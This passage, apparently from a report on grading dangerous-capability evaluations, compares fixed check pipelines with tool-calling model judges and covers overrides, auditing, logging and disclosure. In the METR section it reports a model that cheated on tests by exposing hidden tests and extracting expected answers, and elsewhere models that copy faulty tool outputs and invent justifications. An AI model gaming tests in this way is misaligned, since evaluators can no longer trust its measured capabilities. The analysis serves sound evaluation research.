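Verdicts from exact software checks are more likely to be independent of the judge's, because a calculator's output doesn't depend on what a language model learned about chemistry. But if the judge misreads a mass and enters the wrong number into the calculator, both verdicts depend on the same mistake. A developer could reduce this risk by having a different model or a simple program extract the numbers.

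### When a failed check rejects the answer

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, rejecting every answer that fails a check errs on the side of calling a model safe, because a rejected answer is graded as not capable. In most software, the same rule would be cautious. In the worked example, the judge alone found 80 capable answers. Adding a gate that rejected any answer failing the check reduced this to 76, even though the check passed 95 per cent of capable answers.

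Adding more checks increases the share of capable answers that are wrongly failed. The pipeline for the paracetamol plan had about five checks, covering names, structures, lists, the route and the quantities. If each wrongly fails 5 per cent of capable answers, independently of the others, $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, pass all five. The judge then passes 80 per cent of those, which leaves 62 of the original 100.

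Real checks can do much worse than 5 per cent. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 per cent of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept just 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers. Much of the problem is notation. For example, a checker may fail to recognise that "1/2" equals "0.5". In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based check accepted only 22.2 per cent of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a trained model accepted 78.7 per cent. Gemini will have misjudged some of these answers, but probably not most.

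A checker with this profile can be trusted when it passes an answer but is unreliable when it fails one, so a designer can accept its passes and have the judge review its failures. A gate is also safer when it decides only the rubric item it tests. For the yield check, that item is whether the quantities are consistent.

### The argument against override

Designers who want a gate often have an argument like this in mind:

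1. On the property it tests, the check is more reliable than the judge.
2. The judge can't tell when the check is wrong.
3. Therefore the judge should not overrule the check.

#### Is the check more reliable?

A rule-based checker is often more reliable than a model judge, but perhaps only in its acceptances or only in its rejections. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same set rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so the checker made fewer errors of both kinds. In science, rejections by rule-based checkers are much less trustworthy. Test suites for code have the opposite weakness of passing wrong programs, though some also reject correct ones, as the earlier section on security software described.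 Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

A tool-calling judge may write its own tests, so it matters who wrote a check. In one study that the survey covers, 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models wrote to repair a coding benchmark were defective and rejected the reference solution. A designer who wants to stop the judge from overruling tool verdicts should probably make an exception for checks that the judge has just written.

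#### Can the judge tell when the check is wrong?

Several research groups have tested how models respond to faulty tools. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the correct answer. The models tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47 per cent below their accuracy without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised accuracy by up to 30 per cent.

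Newer models are still easily misled by wrong tool results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from web searches, from another model and from a code interpreter. The models repeated a wrong answer from search results 68.0 per cent of the time when it was plausible, but only 12.6 per cent of the time when it was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. When the code interpreter's result was off by a factor of two or less, the models gave the wrong number in 35.5 per cent of runs, and in 33.5 per cent of runs on problems they could solve without a tool.

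Two Qwen models whose full reasoning is visible mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of the runs in which they passed on a wrong number from the interpreter. In roughly two thirds or more of those runs, they also mentioned the right number. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that repeated a wrong result warned the user. These models could often tell when a check was wrong but didn't act on it, so the claim that a judge can't tell is too strong for them.

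Yang and colleagues also varied how the models received the information. When a tool call returned a wrong number, six models adopted it in 40.2 per cent of cases. They adopted it in 1.8 per cent when the same output came from the user, and in 3.8 per cent when it appeared under a heading for background material. A fixed pipeline can give its results to the judge without a tool call, so its judge might catch a miscalculation more often than a judge that called the calculator itself. But the conditions also differed in whether the model had access to the tool, and the advantage did not appear for search results or for another model's summaries.

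*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares tool failures that return an error message with failures that return a plausible wrong value. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, while Kraishan made one tool fail at a chosen point. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had succeeded. These rates are based on what the models wrote, so they exclude any suspicions the models didn't express.

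Designers can use this difference by making checks report when they fail. If a name converter can't identify "aminophenol" because its position number is missing, it should return an error, not the nearest match.

Asking the model to be careful has mixed results. In Kraishan's experiment, telling the model to check each result made no clear difference. In Yang and colleagues' work, telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered their adoption of wrong numbers from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent, but their adoption of wrong search results fell only from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent. Telling them to compare results with what they already knew worked a little better for search but made them less accurate when the search results were right.

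#### Judges that ignore what they receive

Judges can also fail in the opposite way, by not following the reference they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told 13 judges to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the supplied reference, even when that reference was wrong. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent. One Qwen model's accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, but its reasoning version's fell only to 85.2 per cent.

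GPT-4o was arguably right about the science, since the references were false, but it overrode a verdict it had been told to follow. If designers want a gate, they should enforce it in code, because a judge told to accept a tool verdict may not do so.

In both sets of experiments, models deferred more to plausible errors than to absurd ones. They also deferred less on subjects where they were strong. Dangerous-capability evaluations test rare expert knowledge, where judges are weak and most errors look plausible. A judge is therefore likely to accept a faulty check where a correction would be most valuable.

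Even a correct reference doesn't always improve grading. In *AgentJudgeBench* (August 2026), Verma, Saha and colleagues had six judges grade plans for using software tools. Each judge scored whether a plan chose the right tools, gave them the right inputs, put them in the right order and covered the whole request. A program computed the same four scores by comparing the plan with a correct one. Each judge graded the plans twice, once with the correct plan and once without it.

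Giving judges the correct plan brought some of them closer to the program's scores, but it lowered agreement by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. The drop was mainly on easy requests. Averaged over the five models that wrote the plans, Gemini's agreement fell from 90.7 to 85.1 per cent on easy requests and from 78.7 to 78.0 per cent on hard ones, while GPT-5.4's rose by about a point on hard requests. Part of the difference may come from the prompt used without the correct plan, which had judges start from full marks. That suits easy requests because most of the plans for them are good.

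Verma and colleagues think that the judges follow the reference too closely and penalise plans that would work just as well in a different order. To test this, they gave two judges a reference from a different request. On medium requests, Gemini's agreement was 92.1 per cent with no reference and 86.4 per cent with either the right or the wrong one. They take this as confirmation, but it seems to be evidence against their explanation, because a judge that followed the reference closely should have done far worse with the wrong one. Gemini seems instead to have become stricter whenever it saw a reference, whether or not it was the right one.

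#### Does the conclusion follow?

Overruling a check can be sensible even if the check is more reliable than the judge and the judge can't tell when the check is wrong. In the earlier example of a thousand answers, the errors are independent, so the judge has no insight into the check's mistakes. The check flags 181 answers as capable that the judge would clear. Only 19 of them are capable, so the judge would be right to overrule the check in the other 162 cases, or 90 per cent.

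In that example, the check is worse than the judge at clearing answers. Even if it cleared 92 per cent of them, and so beat the judge at both flagging and clearing, it would still flag about 84 answers that the judge would clear, and 65 of those would not be capable. The judge does well here only because capable answers are rare, which makes a flag from only one of the two more likely to be a false alarm.

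Letting the judge override the check becomes less reliable as models improve. With the original rates, if 500 of the 1,000 answers were capable, the judge would clear 185 answers that the check flagged, and 95 of those would be capable. An override rule that worked well on weaker models would then be wrong more often than not, and each of the 95 errors would understate the model's capability.

The judge can also override the check in the other direction, by flagging answers that the check cleared. With 100 capable answers, it would flag 76 such answers, of which only four would be capable. That is 18 false alarms for each capable answer caught. A developer worried about under-rating a model might accept that ratio, so the two directions need separate rules. The argument against overrides is a much stronger case for forbidding the judge to clear answers that a reliable check has flagged than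 for banning all overrides.

### Limiting what the judge may overrule

In August, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested a compromise in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*. Small models had written four answers to each question, and the grader had to choose which one to return. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept the judge and the candidate answers the same and changed only how much authority the judge had.

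For questions with background documents, the grader returned the majority answer by default. The judge's favourite could replace it only if the favourite appeared word for word in the documents and the majority answer did not. If neither appeared, a newly derived answer that did could replace the majority answer. For arithmetic, the grader returned a newly derived and checked answer if there was one, and otherwise the majority answer.

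| Percentage of questions right | 500 arithmetic questions | 300 document questions | 30 new document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge decides freely | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Restricted rule | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

On the 30 new questions, which Zhang and colleagues used only after finalizing the rule, the free judge was right three times, the majority six times and the restricted rule eight times. The restricted rule replaced the majority answer on eight questions and never turned a right answer into a wrong one, but only six majority answers were right to begin with. The 300 questions are better evidence because the majority was right on 46 of them. The reported test result there (p = 0.031) corresponds to the restricted rule gaining six right answers and losing none.

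The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's authority as cleanly as Zhang and colleagues claim, because their rule can return a newly derived answer and the other methods can't. Four of the eight replacements on the new questions were newly derived answers. The judge's preference played no part on the arithmetic questions, so the improvement there must come from the extra derivation. Only four replacements among the 30 questions show what happened when the judge had to support its choice with evidence.

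The researchers note that they used one pool of answers, one small judge and one training run. They call for a replication with several training runs and a plan registered in advance.

The requirement that the judge support an override is easy to apply to the paracetamol plan. If the yield check fails the 20 grams, the judge could overrule it by quoting a passage that describes the product as damp. A program can confirm that the passage exists, but not that it means what the judge thinks it does. The requirement could also cause under-rating. If a route prediction wrongly fails a new but workable synthesis, there may be no document the judge could quote to defend the synthesis. A human expert would have to review such cases.

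### One model, three time horizons

The treatment of disagreements can change a headline result more than 20-fold. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a whole day.

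The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The software scorer could then record a success although the model hadn't solved the task as intended. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

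| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard practice is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures, overriding the scorer. This may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the runs as successes accepts the scorer's verdict, but the result is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the confidence interval becomes enormous.

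METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Rewording the instructions could therefore change a model's time horizon even under the same rule.

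## Whether the grade can be audited and repeated

METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differ more than 20-fold, and readers can tell why only because METR explained how it treated the cheating runs. But McCaslin and colleagues note that companies' model reports often omit basic details of their methods.

People who call a grade "auditable" may mean any of four things:

- Complete record: the evaluator stored everything the grader did.
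- Repeatability: grading the same answer again gives the same grade.
- Faithful explanation: the stated reasons are what caused the grade.
- Outside checking: someone independent of the evaluator can test whether the grade is right.

A grader can have one of these without the others. A judge that fails every plan is perfectly repeatable. A text-only judge can leave a complete record of its prompt and output while giving reasons it made up. The table rates the two designs, assuming that both keep good logs:

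| | Fixed pipeline | Tool-calling judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Good: designers know which checks to expect, so gaps are easy to spot | Fair: software can log every call, but not why the judge left others out |
| Repeatability | Fair: exact checks repeat, but the final judge may not | Poor: the calls and the verdict can both change |
| Faithful explanation | Poor, except where a gate settles the grade | Poor, with the same exception |
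| Outside checking | Good for the checks, fair for the final grade | Fair: an outsider can rerun each call but must work out what is missing |

### What the record must hold

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives joint advice on this from nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to keep the task log, which shows the tested model at work, and the judge log, which shows the grading. They should also record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, and settings such as prompt templates and scoring rules. They should label each log as coming from a debugging run or the final test. Without these labels, an outsider couldn't tell whether the evaluator had reported the planned final run or picked a convenient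 one.

A grader that uses software checks needs a longer list:

- the answer exactly as the tested model wrote it, and everything an extractor took from it
- the judge's version, provider, settings and prompts, including the descriptions of its tools
- the version of every tool and a dated copy of every database
- the exact input and output of each call, including errors and empty results
- every check that didn't run, and why
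- the combination rule, and every override with its reason and the tool verdict it replaced
- refusals, crashes and repeated attempts

The evaluator should save a copy of each web page cited in the judge's log, which is easy to forget. If the page later changes, an auditor without the copy can't see the evidence the judge used.

Missing checks are harder to record than completed ones because an ordinary log lists only what happened. The software can compare the judge's tool calls with the list of available tools and require a reason for each tool the judge didn't use. Fixed pipelines also need to record checks that didn't run. If the extractor finds no masses, the yield calculation can't run, and a report that lists no faults would look like a pass.

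Here are two sample records for the original paracetamol plan. The version numbers and the judge's reasons are invented.

| Entry | Fixed pipeline | Tool-calling judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Plan 41, full text | Plan 41, full text |
| Judge | Model A, June version, prompt 7 | Model A, June version, prompt 9, five tools |
| Extracted data | 4-aminophenol, 10.9 g; acetic anhydride, no mass; paracetamol, 20 g, "dry" | No separate extraction |
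| Structures (converter 2.1) | Three names converted, all valid | Product confirmed as paracetamol |
| List lookup (copy of 1 June) | One match: acetic anhydride | Not run: "common painkiller" |
| Route (predictor 1.4) | Paracetamol predicted | Not run: "standard route" |
| Yield (calculator 3.0) | Input 10.9 g; maximum 15.1 g; fail | Input 10.9 g; maximum 15.1 g; fail |
| Text search | Not part of the pipeline | "dry" found beside "20 grams" |
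| Verdict on quantities | Fail | Fail |
| Override | None | None |

Both records support the same verdict, and an auditor can confirm the 15.1 grams in a minute. The tool-calling record also contains two opinions, "common painkiller" and "standard route", that the auditor has to accept or test. If the plan had described the product as damp and the judge had overruled the failed yield check for that reason, the last row would need to quote the description and include the overruled verdict.

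### Grading the same answer twice

A calculator returns 15.1 grams every time, but a model judge may give the same plan different grades. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. One cause is that providers process several users' requests together. Providers may also serve the same model at different numerical precision or with different limits on input length, so an outsider who repeats the grading with the same model from another provider may get different grades.

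This variation affects the final judge in both designs. A tool-calling judge may also collect different evidence each time. Suppose, with made-up rates, that a judge correctly fails the 20 grams 95 per cent of the time when it has the yield result, and 50 per cent of the time when it doesn't. A fixed pipeline always supplies the result, so the chance that two runs agree is

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

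If a tool-calling judge runs the calculation in 70 per cent of runs, it fails the item with probability $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.815$. The chance that two runs agree is then

$$0.815^2 + 0.185^2 \approx 0.70$$

But agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy. A judge that finds the plan convincing and never runs the calculation might correctly fail the item only 5 per cent of the time. Two of its runs would also agree 90.5 per cent of the time, nearly always on the wrong grade.

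Grading each answer several times reduces random variation. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show good reporting, the evaluator scores each question five times and takes the median, which for a pass-or-fail item is the majority verdict. In the example, the majority of five runs by the tool-calling judge would correctly fail the item 95 per cent of the time, and two such majorities would agree 91 per cent of the time. The grading would cost five times as much, and it wouldn't correct the errors of the judge that the plan nearly always convinces.

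Measurements of this kind of variation come from agents that perform tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US standards institute NIST, draws on a study of 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs. Across five runs of each task under identical conditions, the same agent often produced different outcomes. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability (a combined measure of consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures) improved only slightly.

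These agents did jobs such as customer service, so their rates can't be used as estimates for judges. But a tool-calling judge is the same general kind of agent, and I see no reason to assume it would be more consistent. An evaluator could apply the study's three measures of consistency to it by checking whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow the same steps and use similar resources. A fixed pipeline without branches follows the same steps by design, so the evaluator would mainly need to check the outcome.

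Two runs of a judge might each fail 80 of 100 plans, but not the same 80, so totals can hide much of the variation. Researchers at Princeton University similarly argue that developers of agents can deal with failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not easily with failures that occur on different tasks each run. An evaluator could send every plan whose grade changes to a human expert, but would have to grade each plan more than once to find those plans.

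A complete record also lets the evaluator repeat only the verdict step, by giving the stored tool results to a fresh copy of the judge. Any variation between these verdicts comes from how the judge interprets the evidence. Extra variation in full reruns comes from which tools the judge called and the inputs it gave them.

### Stated reasons and real causes

Even with a repeatable grade and a full log, an auditor can't be sure why the judge gave that grade. A judge generates its stated reasons the same way as the rest of its output, and those reasons can be wrong about what influenced it. In the experiments with faulty tools described earlier, models invented justifications for wrong results, and some noticed a conflict in their reasoning but gave the wrong number anyway. An evaluator that kept only the final explanation would lose that warning, so the record should include the judge's reasoning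 wherever the provider makes it available.

A logged tool call is firmer evidence than a stated reason because it shows that the judge received a particular result, but it doesn't show that the result affected the grade. A judge might decide to fail a plan because of its style and then run a calculation that happens to support the decision.

An evaluator can test this by changing the evidence. For example, it could replace the 15.1 grams in the stored results with 21 grams, which would make a claimed yield of 20 grams possible, and have the judge grade the plan again. If the judge still fails the item as often as before, the calculation probably didn't cause the failing grades. Because grades vary even when the evidence stays the same, each version needs several runs. Verma and colleagues' swapped references, described earlier, worked as a test of this kind.

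A gate solves the problem for the rubric item it covers. If code fails the item whenever the yield check fails, the record gives the real reason the item failed. This works in either design, provided the check ran and nobody can override its result. If a judge weighs the tool's verdict against other evidence, the judge's explanation needs testing again.

### Are fixed pipelines easier to audit?

The usual case for fixed pipelines rests on two premises: every answer gets the same checks, and anyone with the software can rerun them.

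Being able to rerun a check favours pipelines less than it seems to, because an auditor can rerun a tool-calling judge's call just as easily once its input is in the log. Both designs also depend on databases that change. If a supplier drops a starting material from its catalogue, a plan that passed a purchasability check in June will fail it in September. Without a copy of the June catalogue, the auditor can't tell whether the original result was a mistake.

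A bigger advantage of fixed checks is that they are the same for every answer. For 1,000 plans, the auditor can count 1,000 yield calculations or find an entry explaining each gap. If a tool-calling judge ran the calculation on only 700, somebody has to decide whether the other 300 omissions were reasonable. If the calculation is quick, the auditor can run it on all 300. If the check takes a chemist an hour, the auditor would have to take a sample. If 50 randomly chosen plans contained no missed faults, up to about 15 of the 300 could still have one, at 95 per cent confidence.

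Uniform checks also make comparisons between models fairer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. A judge that examines one model's plans more closely than another's undermines the comparison, even if the rubric is the same.

A pipeline loses some of its advantage once the judge takes over. An auditor might confirm all five tool verdicts and still not know why a plan received six points out of ten. The extraction at the start may also depend on a model, and if it does, rerunning the pipeline can send different numbers to the same calculator.

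A pipeline's log can also be complete and still miss a fault. The record for the paracetamol plan with three litres of water would be repeatable and open to inspection, but it wouldn't show the fault because no check covered solubility. A judge that looked up the solubility would leave a shorter and more useful record. An audit of a pipeline therefore needs an expert to identify which properties the pipeline doesn't check, even when the log is complete.

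The argument holds for records and for outside checking of the tool verdicts, but only partly for repeatability, and it fails for explanations unless there is a gate. Most of the benefit comes from making certain checks mandatory. A judge that must run those checks but can add others would keep that benefit, and the auditor would have to review only the additions.

### Queries and logs that give too much away

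Hazardous material makes a good record harder to create and share. When a grader calls an outside service, as ChemCrow did for some lookups, part of the answer leaves the evaluator's control and may end up in another organisation's logs.

The grader's design affects what information it sends to outside services. A fixed pipeline grading a paracetamol plan might send three compound names, and its designers could review those fields beforehand. A tool-calling judge writes its own queries, so it might search for the product, the quantities and the doubtful step together. For a dangerous plan, such a query could reveal far more than any one name. A filter could block some queries, but it would have to recognise sensitive wording that its designers hadn't seen in advance.

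Local copies of databases prevent this kind of disclosure and preserve the version that the grader used, but they go out of date and can't replace a search of the whole web. They also don't prevent disclosure if the judge runs on its developer's servers, because the developer then receives the entire answer. In that case, the evaluator would need an agreement with the developer or would have to run a judge model itself.

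The judge's log may be more dangerous than the answer being graded, because comments on a flawed plan for something harmful could show a reader how to fix it. In the log for the paracetamol plan, the judge identifies the impossible yield and gives the correct maximum.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the tested model. For tests about weapons or computer attacks, it recommends that evaluators withhold the questions from the public but describe how they created and validated them, perhaps with synthetic examples.

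An evaluator could also publish how many answers each check covered, failed and left unresolved, along with the number of overrides. It could add a digital fingerprint of the full log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An institute that later received the log could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the original.

None of this lets the public check a grade. Readers have to rely on the third party's statement, which is much more useful if it specifies whether reviewers read every log, a random sample or only a description of the method. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters more when nobody else can see the evidence.

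### When the judge refuses to grade

A judge model may treat a dangerous answer as content it shouldn't handle. This happened in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a project that built public evidence about the risks covered by the EU's code of practice. The project tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

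The pipeline uses a reference answer or fixed rule wherever the benchmark provides one. Otherwise two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, apply the benchmark's rubric independently. To validate the judges, the researchers had two people grade a random sample of the responses without seeing any other grades. Claude refused to score 12 of those responses.

The sample sizes show where the refusals fell:

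| Risk | Responses graded by both people | Also graded by Claude | Kappa between people and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 15 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Cyber offence | 25 | 25 | 0.84 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 49 | 0.71 |
| All | 95 | 83 | 0.79 |

The differences imply that Claude refused to grade ten of the 15 CBRN responses and only two of the other 80. Its perfect agreement on CBRN therefore comes from only five responses, which may have been the easy ones. Claude's overall kappa of 0.79 was close to the 0.82 between the two people, but that comparison also leaves out the refused responses. GPT-5.6 Luna graded all 15 CBRN responses, with a kappa of 0.84.

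Leaving out answers that the judge refuses to grade can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 answers show a dangerous capability, and the judge refuses to grade half of those 20 but grades all the rest correctly. If the evaluator drops the refused answers, 10 of the remaining 90 show the capability, or 11 per cent. If the evaluator counts them as failures by the model, the figure is 10 per cent. To get the true figure of 20 per cent, the evaluator would have to grade the refused answers some other way. Asking the same judge again may not help, because the refusal depends on the content.

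An evaluator should therefore record a refusal as a separate result and send the answer to another judge, a version of the model without refusal training, or a human expert. The evaluator should also note who gave the grade. A fixed pipeline has a small advantage here, because its software checks can finish even if the judge refuses. A tool-calling judge may refuse before running any checks, or halfway through, leaving a record that covers only the less worrying part of the plan.

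#### What an open pipeline lets outsiders check

Emmerson and colleagues released their code, data and results so that others could rerun the tests, and they keep harmful responses out of the public dashboard. Readers can trace a model's overall rating to the benchmarks behind it and change how the dashboard combines results. Switching from average to worst-case results lowers the models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100, a drop that readers could not have seen from a published average alone.

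Rerunning the code may not reproduce the same test, because another model rewords the questions and places them in invented scenarios. A human rater who compared 96 of these versions with the originals found that 83 per cent still tested the same harm. An auditor who generated new versions could therefore get a different result even if nothing else changed, so the record should include the exact wording.

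Openness also doesn't guarantee that readers will understand a result. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 15 agreed that they could find the sources, methods and limitations, but only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent. They rated their own understanding, so the true figures may be lower.

### What reporting standards require

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for chemical and biological tests, has three criteria for model judges. Each has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit:

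| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Name the base model | State whether anyone fine-tuned or otherwise modified it, and describe the changes |
| The grading process | Briefly describe the rubric, the instructions and how the judge assessed answers | Give an example prompt, redacted if necessary; state whether the judge graded more than once and how the scores were combined |
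| Validation | State whether anyone compared the judge with human experts, another model judge or neither; describe any experts | Give a measure of agreement and state whether it covers all the answers or a subset |

Under STREAM, a report can earn full credit for validation without any validation if it briefly explains why there was none. This is consistent with STREAM's purpose, which is to improve reporting, not to rate the tests. Full credit therefore doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

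STREAM covers tools indirectly. Its example of a modified judge includes access to a database of laboratory protocols, so evaluators using a tool-calling judge would have to disclose its tools for full credit. Another criterion requires them to report any scoring details that could meaningfully affect the results, which would seem to include a gate or a rule for overrides. But the three criteria for judges don't require a list of the checks that ran on each answer, so two evaluators could report the same judge, prompt and tools even if one's judge called the yield calculator on every plan and the other's never called it.

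NIST's voluntary guidance has a wider scope, covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to the researchers at Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

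The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further and make transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. In their work, a language model checks each transcript against set rules and quotes the evidence for any violation. An auditor could use the same method on judge logs that are too long for people to read, but would then depend on another model judge. Transcripts that contain hazardous answers could go only to trusted reviewers.

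Item-level results and transcripts would reveal much of what STREAM leaves open about a tool-calling judge. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose the judge's prompt and model version, and how far humans audited its grades. The International Network recommends validating a judge against a representative sample of human grades. It also calls for full logs, which would naturally include tool calls, but it doesn't name dated copies of databases or reasons for skipping a check.

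The EU's code of practice matters most to companies whose models fall under the rules for systemic risk. Emmerson and colleagues explain that Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges those companies to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, but doesn't specify which technical tests would provide meaningful evidence. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

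When a model grades a test, the grading presumably has to be reproducible as well as the tested model's results. A company could store the tested model's answers and have an independent group grade them again with the same judge, tools and databases. If the provider had withdrawn that version of the judge, the group could still rerun the software checks but would need a new judge for everything else.
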